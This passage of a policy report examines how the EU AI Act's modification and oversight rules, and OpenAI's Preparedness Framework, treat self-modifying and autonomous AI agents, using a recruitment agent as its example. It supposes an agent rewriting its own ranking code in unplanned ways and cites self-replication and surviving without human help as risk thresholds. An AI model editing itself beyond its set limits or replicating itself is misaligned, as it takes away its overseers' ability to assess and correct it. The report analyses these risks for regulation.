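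These powers are easiest to use with a system that gives recommendations, such as a ranking of candidates that a recruiter can ignore. If an agent has already sent the rejection letters, reversing the output takes more than ignoring it, so effective oversight would have to include an approval point before the letters go out.

Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn must remove or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For instance, a recruitment system that learns from the careers of people it recommended gets no data on how the people it rejected would have performed.

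A "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. CERRE explains that Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Article 43(4)* exempts changes that result from learning if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require reassessment.

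Applied to a recruitment agent, these rules separate the three properties fairly well.

| What happens | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The frozen agent finds a new way to compare candidates | Probably not, because the system hasn't changed |
| It learns within limits that the provider set and documented | No |
| It learns beyond those limits | Yes, if this affects compliance or the intended purpose |
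| Someone adds an unplanned tool that analyses videos of candidates | Likely, if the tool affects compliance |
| The agent rewrites its own ranking code in an unplanned way | Yes, if this affects compliance or the intended purpose |

The first row shows a limit of the approach. A new method could be as harmful as new code, but the rules on modification cover only changes to the system or its purpose, so oversight and risk management have to deal with the method.

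The last row raises the question of who is responsible for a change the agent makes. The definition depends on the change, so it could cover one made by the agent. But CERRE says the duties fall on the original provider or on a third party that modifies the system. An agent can't take on legal duties, so the rules would have to assign the change to one of the companies involved.

CERRE finds another gap when a provider adds planning and tools to a general-purpose system, because the system might then take part in a high-risk activity that nobody chose to use it for. Under the Act, a company becomes responsible as a provider when it changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one. This rule is hard to apply if the purpose results from the agent's own choices.

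Providers also have some influence over how strict the rules are. CERRE points out that the broader the initial assessment, the fewer later changes require reassessment. A provider might therefore describe future changes so loosely that almost anything would fit. CERRE says changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, and recommends that the Commission publish criteria and examples. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in predictable rules and fewer assessments, gave support or input to CERRE's series of papers.

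### When the EU rules apply

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act and postpones most of its high-risk rules, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Recital 40 of the Omnibus (available on EUR-Lex) gives two new dates for Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 15.

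- **2 December 2027** for systems with a listed high-risk purpose, such as recruitment.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems in products covered by the EU safety laws that the Act lists.

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same dates. Recital 40 doesn't mention Section 5, which contains Article 43, but there is little to assess under Article 43 until the high-risk requirements apply.

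The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period for older systems. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, so a self-modifying agent might lose it through its own edits, although the recital doesn't mention that case.

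For some products, the Commission can limit how far Articles 9 to 15 apply where another EU safety law gives equal or better protection. Human oversight of such a product may then depend on that law.

### How OpenAI divides the risks

Developers also set rules for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* identifies dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. The first version, a beta published in December 2023, gave one score for both acting without direction and improving AI, in a category called "model autonomy". The category's upper levels included a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, carry out AI research independently, and do machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement.

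The second version, from April 2025, separated them and made "AI self-improvement" one of three tracked categories, along with biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

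OpenAI made "long-range autonomy" and "autonomous replication and adaptation" separate research categories, which meant it would study them but set no High or Critical thresholds for them. The framework describes long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI reserved tracking for risks that met several criteria, including measurability and severe potential harm.

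The split made it possible to require safeguards for one ability without waiting for the other. It also meant long-range autonomy didn't trigger safeguards by itself, though it could contribute to a model's cybersecurity rating.

Neither category corresponds exactly to the properties discussed here. A model could speed up OpenAI's research enormously by helping engineers build its successor, without changing anything in itself. Long-range autonomy is closer to autonomy of means, but an agent can also follow 300 steps that somebody else chose. No category covers learning during use. However, the 2025 version does call for a new assessment, even if a model's parameters have not changed, when significant new features or other changes in how OpenAI deploys it mean the existing reports on it no longer reasonably apply.
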